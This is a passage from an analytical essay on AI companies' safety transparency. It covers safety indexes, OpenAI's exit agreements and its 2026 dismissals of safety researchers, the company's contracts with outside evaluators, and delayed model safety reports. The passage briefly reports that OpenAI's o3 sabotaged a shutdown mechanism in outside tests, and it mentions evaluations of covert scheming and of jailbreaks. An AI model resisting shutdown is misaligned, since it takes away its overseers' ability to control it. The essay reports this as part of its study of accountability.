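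The institute uses the survey to get information that companies haven't published. Sixteen of the 34 questions are about whistleblowing policies. OpenAI's exit agreements had drawn criticism on that subject in 2024. The institute documents its evidence in the report's appendices, so answering the survey is a form of disclosure.

The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. This is partly because taking part is one of the 37 indicators and the answers give the experts more to credit, but companies with better practices are probably also more willing to describe them. The same two explanations apply to the Transparency Index, where some companies wrote their own reports. Wan and colleagues tried to separate them by looking at six indicators where a company could earn the point only through something already public, such as open weights or a change log. Companies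 that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six on these, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the one in overall scores, which suggests that much of the overall difference came from the effort companies put into reporting.

It is hard to link a specific disclosure to a bad grade. Meta is the most plausible example, since it was the only company to improve and the institute praised its more detailed safety framework. But the institute also observed that Meta and four other developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Those deadlines are at least as likely as a D grade to have prompted Meta's changes.

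The grades also do little to discourage companies from withdrawing commitments. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. The reviewers objected strongly, but Anthropic kept the highest grade because it did comparatively well on nearly everything else. An overall grade averages so many measures that a company can withdraw an important promise with little effect on its ranking.

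Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own priorities. A company gets credit for answering the survey and for endorsing an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. A company that disagrees with the institute about the risks from advanced AI will score a little worse for that reason alone, so it can more easily dismiss a poor grade.

### When the results don't support the conclusion

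In May 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, released a new version of his scorecard of AI companies' safety practices and a website about the companies' risk assessments. Two weeks later he published a post titled *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. It argued that the results companies published from evals (tests of what a model can do) mostly didn't justify their claims that their models were safe. The post dealt mainly with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

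His main complaint was that the companies did not explain how their test results supported their conclusions. OpenAI, for example, reported four tests of o3's knowledge and troubleshooting ability in biology. The model did well on the first and equalled or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still treated o3 as below its high-risk threshold, and did not explain why or what result would have changed that judgment. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind gave results on six multiple-choice biology tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not say what it would mean to cross them.

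Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies often underestimated their models because they didn't do enough to elicit the models' best performance. A model may fail a test because it lacks a tool that real users would give it or gets only one attempt. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, success on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised its own score on a test of AI research ability from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he had picked these examples because they were bad, and that companies published too little for a systematic study. The examples still show that a reported number can depend heavily on choices the reader doesn't see, as IBM's two error rates for face analysis did.

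Wan and colleagues also scored OpenAI's o3 for the 2025 Transparency Index, where OpenAI was one of only four companies out of 13 to earn the point for evaluating risks before release and publishing the results. The model's safety testing earned credit in the index but failed Stein-Perlman's review, because the index records whether a company published an evaluation, while Stein-Perlman asked whether the evaluation showed what the company claimed. Somebody who saw only the index score could easily place too much confidence in the testing.

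Stein-Perlman thought companies should find it easy to improve their reporting by explaining how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, but that better elicitation would take more resources. In the 2025 index, only IBM had published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk evaluation.

### Publishing to the rubric, or ignoring it

Two common objections to scoring are that companies can publish whatever earns points, whether or not it is useful, and that they can ignore their scores if they don't care about them.

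IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, and published information that most or all of the other companies withheld. This included code for training and running the model and an estimate that its Granite model had cost about $10 million to build. Nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of sample answers that the researchers had given companies, which can look like the first problem. But when a rubric requires specific facts that outsiders can check, we want companies to tailor their disclosures to it.

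The objection is stronger where points are easy to earn. Average scores for data labour rose from 17% to 50% between 2023 and 2024, but among companies that hadn't ruled out using outside workers, the 2024 average was only 36%. Companies also chose which model to submit in 2024, and the researchers couldn't confirm that it was the most important one rather than just the best documented. The stricter indicators of 2025 dealt with some of these weaknesses but made it much harder to see whether companies had improved. I don't see a way to avoid this trade-off entirely, because companies learn to satisfy an unchanged rubric with little effort.

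xAI did not submit a report to the Transparency Index in 2024 or 2025. It tied with the image-generation company Midjourney for the lowest score in 2025, at 14 points, and its grade from the Future of Life Institute then fell to an F. Critics were separately attacking it over missing safety documents for its Grok models. These scores did not create enough pressure to make xAI take part.

The larger developers seem to care somewhat more about their scores. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. That seems plausible, although it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Meta let their scores drop so far.

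Companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they withheld some information because they feared lawsuits over training data or wanted to protect trade secrets. Sometimes they didn't have the information, or would have needed lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to agree to release it. A public score might help staff get that agreement, but it is unlikely to outweigh a serious legal risk. In 2025 Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same statement that the information was proprietary. The public can at least see that Anthropic is withholding something, but the facts remain undisclosed.

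The companies whose customers had a use for the information responded most. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products. Amazon's AI business is similar, but it scored only 39, so the type of customer isn't the whole explanation. New information made up about half of the 2024 scores of Writer, AI21 Labs and the German company Aleph Alpha. OpenAI, whose models raised more concern about severe risks, disclosed only one new item in the same exercise.

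Scores may have more effect through the people who use them than through companies' wish to do well. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's study of Ranking Digital Rights, an older index that scores technology and telecommunications companies on free expression and privacy. Kogen read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clear influence and was a useful resource for social movements. Scores may also have influenced AI law, which companies would find harder to ignore than a ranking. According to Wan and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress both drew on the 2023 Transparency Index for their disclosure requirements.

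## OpenAI's exit agreements and what staff may say, 2024 to 2026

Transparency scores measure what companies choose to publish. Employees know much more, but a contract can stop them from sharing it. In May 2024 a journalist revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to give up the right to criticise it, and the company withdrew the terms within six days. Because much of the paperwork leaked, outsiders can compare what OpenAI's executives said about the terms with the documents those executives had signed.

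### Six days in May 2024

On Monday 13 May OpenAI presented a version of ChatGPT that talks. Soon afterwards the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike resigned. Together they had led the superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike's whole announcement was "I resigned", and neither man explained his decision at first.

On Friday 17 May, Piper (2024) explained in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* why former employees said so little. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the ownership stake they had already earned as part of their pay, which was likely to be worth millions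 of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, confirmed publicly that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum to leave without signing.

After the article was published, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this to be a new policy, but when she asked, the spokesperson would say only that the statement "reflects reality".

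The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity and said the company was changing it. He wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about it. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote in a message to staff, which also leaked, that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier.

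On 22 May, Vox published documents that made these explanations harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter that required departing staff to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that holds staff equity, which gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel the equity or block its sale. He may not have read them closely. OpenAI didn't answer when Vox asked about the contradiction.

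The documents also showed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign. Two were given seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing could affect their equity. Another former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that he would be shut out of tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can turn their shares into cash. As Vox pointed out, OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

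That evening OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses (promises not to criticise) from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones. It wrote to them on Thursday 23 May. NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* quotes a spokesperson's statement that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

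OpenAI conceded more as the coverage continued. It first said that nobody would lose equity, then that it would change the paperwork. It didn't start contacting former staff to release them until Vox had the documents. If Kwon was right about when the team found the clause, OpenAI may have been planning to remove it anyway, but that wouldn't explain why the general release came in the same week as the two articles. The apology was also embarrassing, which makes it stronger evidence that criticism worked.

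### What OpenAI withdrew and what it kept

In its memo to former staff, OpenAI promised not to take away their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce non-disparagement clauses or non-solicitation clauses, which typically restrict former employees from recruiting their old colleagues.

The promise had an exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements, in which the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly reported that OpenAI had released a majority of past employees, not all of them. Prominent people are presumably more likely to negotiate a mutual agreement, so the exception may have covered some of the people outsiders most wanted to hear from.

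OpenAI did not lift the separate duty to keep company information confidential. A former employee could now call the company reckless, but could not necessarily reveal the test result or internal message that led them to think so. The episode is therefore limited evidence about safety disclosure, because the public gained more access to former employees' opinions than to the facts behind them.

OpenAI also kept its discretion over tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. This is weaker than the promise Vox had called for, which was never to exclude a critic. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* noted that it was unclear whether someone who had refused to sign and believed their equity was gone would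 get it back. The memo's wording implies that such a person had never lost it, in which case OpenAI had kept people quiet with a threat it never carried out.

Outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from the period, noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release. A former employee who stayed silent might have had nothing to say, or might still have been under an agreement that forbade mentioning it. The title refers to warrant canaries, which are notices on a company's website that it has never received a secret order for customer data. The company removes the notice if such an order arrives. A former employee who states that they are under no such agreement gives the public similar evidence.

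Better evidence came in April 2025, when a group of former employees filed a court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit practices. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, so he was not a neutral witness. But under the old terms he could have lost his equity for such an accusation, and his making it openly suggests that the release from those terms was real and had lasted.

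### A published policy on raising concerns

The reversal helped people who had left but did much less for current staff, who know the most about new models. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, describes a June 2024 open letter that called for a way for employees to act if their company was endangering safety. That summer, US senators asked OpenAI how it treated staff who raised concerns. In a public statement covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman said OpenAI had removed the equity and silence clauses in May so that employees could "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so".

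OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns. In July 2025 it was still the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Its rivals, which had not been through a scandal over silencing staff, are a rough comparison group, but a comparison with only one company on one side can't prove much. OpenAI also attracted more attention than its rivals on almost every subject, and the pressure on it may not have been only reputational, since senators who ask questions can pass whistleblower laws.

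The same finding shows that the pressure had not spread to other companies. A year after the exit agreements became public, none of OpenAI's rivals had followed it in publishing their rules, though some may since have disclosed part of them in answers to the institute's survey.

A policy sets out a procedure for employees but doesn't show what happens to those who use it, and several disputes at OpenAI have been about this. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated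 against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Both times the company gave a reason unrelated to safety advocacy, and the public could not tell whether it was the real one.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three more researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. All three were well known for their safety work. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper urging companies to preserve the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works through a problem, which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face. Wang had signed an open letter in which more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for slower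 development.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times republished, traced the dismissals to a suspected leak. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in several employees, including these three, whom it asked to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that the leak had come through Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research who had helped METR with its inquiry. The phones showed that some of the three had set their chats with him on Signal, a messaging app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate, simultaneous meetings and dismissed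 them.

OpenAI told KJZZ (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the fired employees had each broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said that using Signal was not approved, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers say that they never received a written explanation, and that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason in person:

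- Korbak says the reason was how he communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says that he had permission and had taken out the company's secrets.
- Wang says the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove this access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

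All three deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside researchers. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, as thezvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. They did not ask for their jobs back.

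OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October, and The Indian Express (2026) printed the full text. They denied that the dismissals were related to speaking out. They cited a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond the matters in the letter, but did not say what it was. They agreed that the industry needed to keep models open to monitoring, and promised details of contracts with outside evaluators within weeks. A research leader had already told staff on 7 October that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

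Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Three different explanations, all given orally, look like pretexts. Wang's looks especially weak, since a spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. But somebody had apparently told a reporter about a closely guarded design, and any company would have scrutinized staff who used disappearing messages with an outsider. A single investigation covering all three people would also explain why they were fired at once. OpenAI could have settled more of this by describing the breach, although privacy and employment law may have made that difficult.

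The events of 2024 made OpenAI's silence more damaging to the company. Thezvi observed that most outsiders who discussed the dismissals believed the researchers, and thought this natural given OpenAI's record. OpenAI's earlier explanations had conflicted with its own documents, so it could not expect people to accept a vague one.

All three employees criticised OpenAI in public about a week after it dismissed them, apparently without anyone threatening their equity, so the dismissals don't show that the company had brought back its old exit terms. OpenAI said it dismissed them over confidentiality, which its 2024 changes had not covered. Those changes let former employees criticise the company, but what current employees could tell an outside safety researcher remained unsettled.

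### What became of the contracts with outside evaluators

OpenAI announced the contracts on 16 November, about five weeks after its reply. It had signed with four organisations, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms in detail.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may talk to |
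| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; the scope of a second, broader assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

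The rules on publication are better than critics might have feared. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers should at least learn where the gaps are.

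On 12 September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but few people think the contracts provide it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In the same report, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be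 narrower than METR had proposed.

In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff office space and access to its internal tools and systems, using the same phrase, "employee-like access". It also told employees not to share certain things with METR, including model architectures (the basic designs of its models). Both companies evidently regard these designs as too valuable to share, but Anthropic's agreement suggests that a company can protect them without restricting evaluators to a short list of approved staff.

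The contracts also partly meet the researchers' request for clear rules. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage an employee who wants to tell an evaluator about a problem in confidence, particularly after three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over contact with outsiders.

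The letter can't have started the process that led to these contracts. Altman had made his promise almost four weeks earlier, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, and OpenAI was already finalising the agreements on 9 October. When OpenAI announced them, it cited its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California had also filed a lawsuit against the company that week. The letter and the press coverage may have made it harder for OpenAI to back out, but a rival's pledge and pressure from governments better explain the contracts.

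### Do companies give way because they fear losing staff?

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued after the dismissals that public criticism of AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He thinks it works because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies are afraid that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need.

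The events of May 2024 fit this argument well. Vox's sources described an uproar inside OpenAI, and each time the company backed down, it told current as well as former employees. But equity often makes up most of what OpenAI's staff expect to earn, so the threat to take it away alarmed everyone who might leave, including people with no interest in safety. OpenAI also had legal reasons to back down. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

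OpenAI staff had used the threat of leaving even more forcefully six months earlier, for a different purpose. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and he was back within five days. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, most of them preferred to work at a more traditional startup, whose commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions. Fear of losing staff can clearly influence the company's decisions, but it pushes them towards whatever most of the staff want, which may not be more caution or more openness.

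In October 2026 the grievance was about safety, and it directly affected only three people. OpenAI answered their letter within a day and spent much of its reply reassuring its researchers, which suggests it cared what they thought. But it stood by the dismissals and did not disclose the reason. Fear of losing talent had not stopped it from firing three prominent safety researchers. Wiblin could reply that OpenAI would have treated them worse, or dropped the evaluators, if it had not been worried about everyone else. That is possible, but the public record can't confirm it.

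Pressure through staff can also weaken as people leave. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who focused on the safety of very advanced AI were being "increasingly marginalized". An employee who resigns in protest may briefly embarrass the company but can no longer argue with managers or refuse a task. Dismissals have the same effect and may frighten those who stay. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or to raise safety concerns. If that is common, OpenAI will face less of the internal criticism that Wiblin's argument depends on.

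To test the argument properly, we would need to know how many people resigned or turned down job offers after each episode, but only the companies have those figures. The best available hint is the open letter that Wang signed. She put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading developers. Losing that many people at once would hurt any of these companies. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job and unvested equity, so a company may reasonably doubt that many of the signatories would leave.

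## Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, released without safety reports

When employees can't speak freely, the public depends heavily on the safety reports that developers publish with their models. In spring 2025, Google and OpenAI each released an important model, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 respectively, without one. Critics noticed quickly, and both companies published more about safety over the following weeks. Google's case is easier to study because the company revised the same document several times, so outsiders can compare the versions.

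### Google's explanations and the first report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat rival systems on standard tests, but published nothing about its safety. Within days, the newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and pointed out that Google's announcement didn't mention safety. Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, did not reply to the newsletter's request for comment before publication.

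On 2 April a Google spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer a question about whether British or American government institutes had also tested it (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a different explanation. She said the model was an "experimental" release, which Google makes available in a limited way to collect feedback, and that Google would publish the report with the production launch. But TIME noted that Google had offered the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users days before she spoke.

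Google had treated Gemini 2.0 Pro, an earlier model, similarly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of these reports, contains none for that model. In a footnote, Google explains that the model was only ever experimental. If the "experimental" label exempts a model from reporting, a company can avoid publishing a report for as long as it keeps the label.

The first report, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), has seven numbered pages, although Fortune counted six and TIME eight. It is dated 16 April, 22 days after the release. That date matches the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI and was organising protests against Google, so its account needs checking. Its dates are mostly accurate, but it rounds the 22 days up to "almost a month".

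PauseAI and TIME both say that Google replaced the card with a longer version on 28 April. The version Google now keeps online dates from 9 May, but PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* links to an earlier copy archived on 2 May. A longer technical report followed in June.

### What each version added

The April card contained many benchmark scores but little about safety. Google reported five automated comparisons with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, but gave no results on dangerous capabilities and did not mention any outside testers. Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon".

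Kahn and Nolan reported a thread on X in which Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested two possible reasons for the gaps. Google might not have finished its safety testing, or it might have decided to withhold the results until it released the model to everyone.

The longer version added about eight pages on severe risks. Google's safety framework sets capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, and lower alert thresholds as early warnings. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels but had passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. It had solved four of the 12 hardest challenges in a new hacking test. Google said it would therefore test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

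This was significant news about a model that had been freely available for 34 days. Outsiders could also check some of it, because Google had published one of its own sets of hacking challenges, and its test of AI research ability came from METR, which makes it available to anyone.

Other results were harder to assess. The two cards give different scores for the model Google released in March, even though both compare it with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

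| Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, in percentage points | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to text | -3.6 | -7.0 |
| Unsafe answers about images | -4.2 | -0.8 |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6 | +4.3 |

Google explained in May that it had improved its tests. That is a legitimate reason to change the numbers, but neither model card includes the test questions or the underlying rates, so readers can't judge which numbers are more accurate.

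The longer version also mentioned "third party external testers" for the first time. Google did not name them, and it reported only its own results on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. For chemistry, Google's staff used only multiple-choice questions and left broader assessments to the outside testers, whose findings Google did not report.

The new version also left unclear whether Google had finished its tests before the release. In April Google had listed its dangerous-capability evaluations among those "held prior to release". By May it had removed that phrase and moved those evaluations to a separate section. It also wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that the next model was unlikely to reach a critical level. Under Google's policy, if a model stays below the alert thresholds, its results can cover its successors until the next round of testing. So Google could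 have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before completing these tests without breaking its own rules. The edit may have been only stylistic, but Bankston's first suspicion remains plausible.

Google's June report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers the whole family of models and describes their safety results as robust. According to PauseAI, it still did not name the outside testers or say whether any government was involved.

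### Was the report already on its way?

Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". The White House pledge sets no deadline for reports, which gives Google's claim some support. But Google could hardly deny that it owed a report. It had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as more powerful than its rivals, which put the model within the pledge's scope, and the pledge has no exception for experimental models.

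The word "forthcoming" is weak evidence that Google had planned to publish in April anyway. The spokesperson first used it eight days after the release, when Transformer had already criticised Google and asked it for comment. Google could have said the same thing if it had only just decided to write a report.

There are better reasons to believe Google. The benchmark results in the first card date from March. The card is short and fairly generic, so it would not have taken long to prepare. Google's list also dates the cards for two Gemini 2.0 models to 10 and 15 April. Google may have been working through a backlog, although it could equally have started on it because of the criticism.

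Doshi had linked the model card to the production launch, but Google published it while still calling the model a preview and saying the final version would come later. Google probably would have published a card eventually, but the criticism probably made it do so sooner.

Google had already promised the dangerous-capability results in its first card when Bankston complained that they were missing, so his complaint can't have prompted the promise. Earlier critics may still have influenced it.

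### The letter from 60 parliamentarians

Journalists had been asking since early April whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini, but it published three documents on this model without saying whether the institute had been involved.

On 29 August PauseAI's British branch published an open letter from 60 members of the UK Parliament, whom its supporters had lobbied by email. They included a former defence secretary, Des Browne. The signatories accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit, and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, sets out their three demands:

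- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever label it carries.
- It should commit to a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models.
- For each release, it should name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested the model and say exactly when they did so.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. In the same statement, it said that its models undergo rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March, although most people would take the statement to mean that the institute had tested it before release. Nolan's article quotes the statement without mentioning this timing, so someone who read only that article could easily have been misled.

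Google also named three other testers to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It had ignored an earlier press question about government testing, and it had no product launch or other obvious reason to release this information in late August. The admission about the institute was also embarrassing. We can therefore attribute this disclosure to public pressure with more confidence than anything else Google disclosed about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The disclosure took five months, and Google made it to a reporter rather than in the safety report.

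Google's answer partly met the third demand, naming testers but giving no exact dates. The public still did not know what the testers had found, whether the three private organisations had started before the release, or whether the American institute had been involved. Neither TIME nor Nolan reports that Google accepted the first two demands.

PauseAI's case that Google broke its promises is stronger on openness than on testing. The Seoul signatories agreed to consider results from outside evaluations "as appropriate", which gives a company wide discretion to release a model without them. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the spirit of that commitment. But Google went months without answering a direct question, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks.

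Some people who worry about AI risk disliked the letter's emphasis on reporting at release. They argued that a powerful model may be most dangerous while a company is using it internally, so a report on release day comes too late. Others replied that the delay mattered mainly because it suggested Google had skipped testing it had promised to do before release. If they are right, a company could publish its reports on time and still skip the testing.

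The choice of target is also weak evidence of which company behaved worst. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London. He had concluded that voluntary commitments weren't working and wanted regulation instead, so an evasive answer from Google could be as useful to him as a full one.

### OpenAI's two omissions

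By TIME's count, OpenAI had released its deep research tool 22 days before publishing the tool's safety report, the same delay as Google's, although OpenAI probably published the report when it had always planned to. When Transformer asked about the missing report, OpenAI provided some information about its testing. This helped one journalist and his readers, but it did not replace a report that anyone can consult.

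OpenAI refused to publish a safety report at all for GPT-4.1, which it released in April. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored higher on many benchmarks. As Kahn and Nolan pointed out, OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. The safety report on GPT-4o described some risks, which OpenAI judged too small to prevent its release. Without a new report, nobody outside the company could tell whether those risks were greater in GPT-4.1.

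OpenAI had a better defence than Google under the wording of the White House pledge, because GPT-4.1 wasn't the most powerful model OpenAI released that week. But a weaker model can still affect more people. A researcher at SplxAI, a company that tests the security of AI models, told CyberScoop that he expected many businesses to upgrade to GPT-4.1 from OpenAI's most popular model for companies. His team had needed four to five hours to write instructions that worked well with the new model. Less specialised businesses would probably reuse their old instructions, which could introduce new vulnerabilities.

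OpenAI still published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini, but in the same week it revised its safety framework. It would no longer test models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" level of risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some governance experts praised OpenAI for announcing these changes openly, while others were alarmed by the changes themselves.

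### The Safety Evaluations Hub

In May OpenAI launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a website where it posts test results for its models. *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* describes four types of test:

- harmful content: whether a model refuses requests for things like hateful material or illicit advice;
- jailbreaks: whether it still refuses when someone words a request to get around its safety training;
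- hallucinations: how often it makes factual errors;
- instruction hierarchy: whose instructions it follows when OpenAI, the developer of an app and the app's user want different things.

Some of the results are unflattering. eWeek reported that scores for following an app developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones ranged from 0.15 to 0.77. Tom's Guide welcomed the hub but said it wasn't immediately clear what all the information meant.

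The hub could not replace a full safety report. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the hub as covering dangerous capabilities, but none of its four categories covers biological weapons, hacking, or resistance to human control. Soon after the launch, Palisade Research, an outside group, reported that in its tests o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, even when told to allow the shutdown.

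OpenAI had already published these kinds of results in its system cards, so the hub's main contribution was to gather them in one place and keep them up to date. OpenAI also decides what to include. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quotes OpenAI describing the results as "a subset" of its safety evaluations.

In the announcement that Engadget quotes, OpenAI said it launched the hub to help people follow the safety of its systems over time and to communicate "proactively". It didn't mention GPT-4.1 or its critics. The hub appeared about a month after the GPT-4.1 release, so it may have been a response, but OpenAI could also have started building it earlier. Without an admission or any sign of when the work began, there is little reason to credit the criticism for the hub.

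### Did later reports arrive on time?

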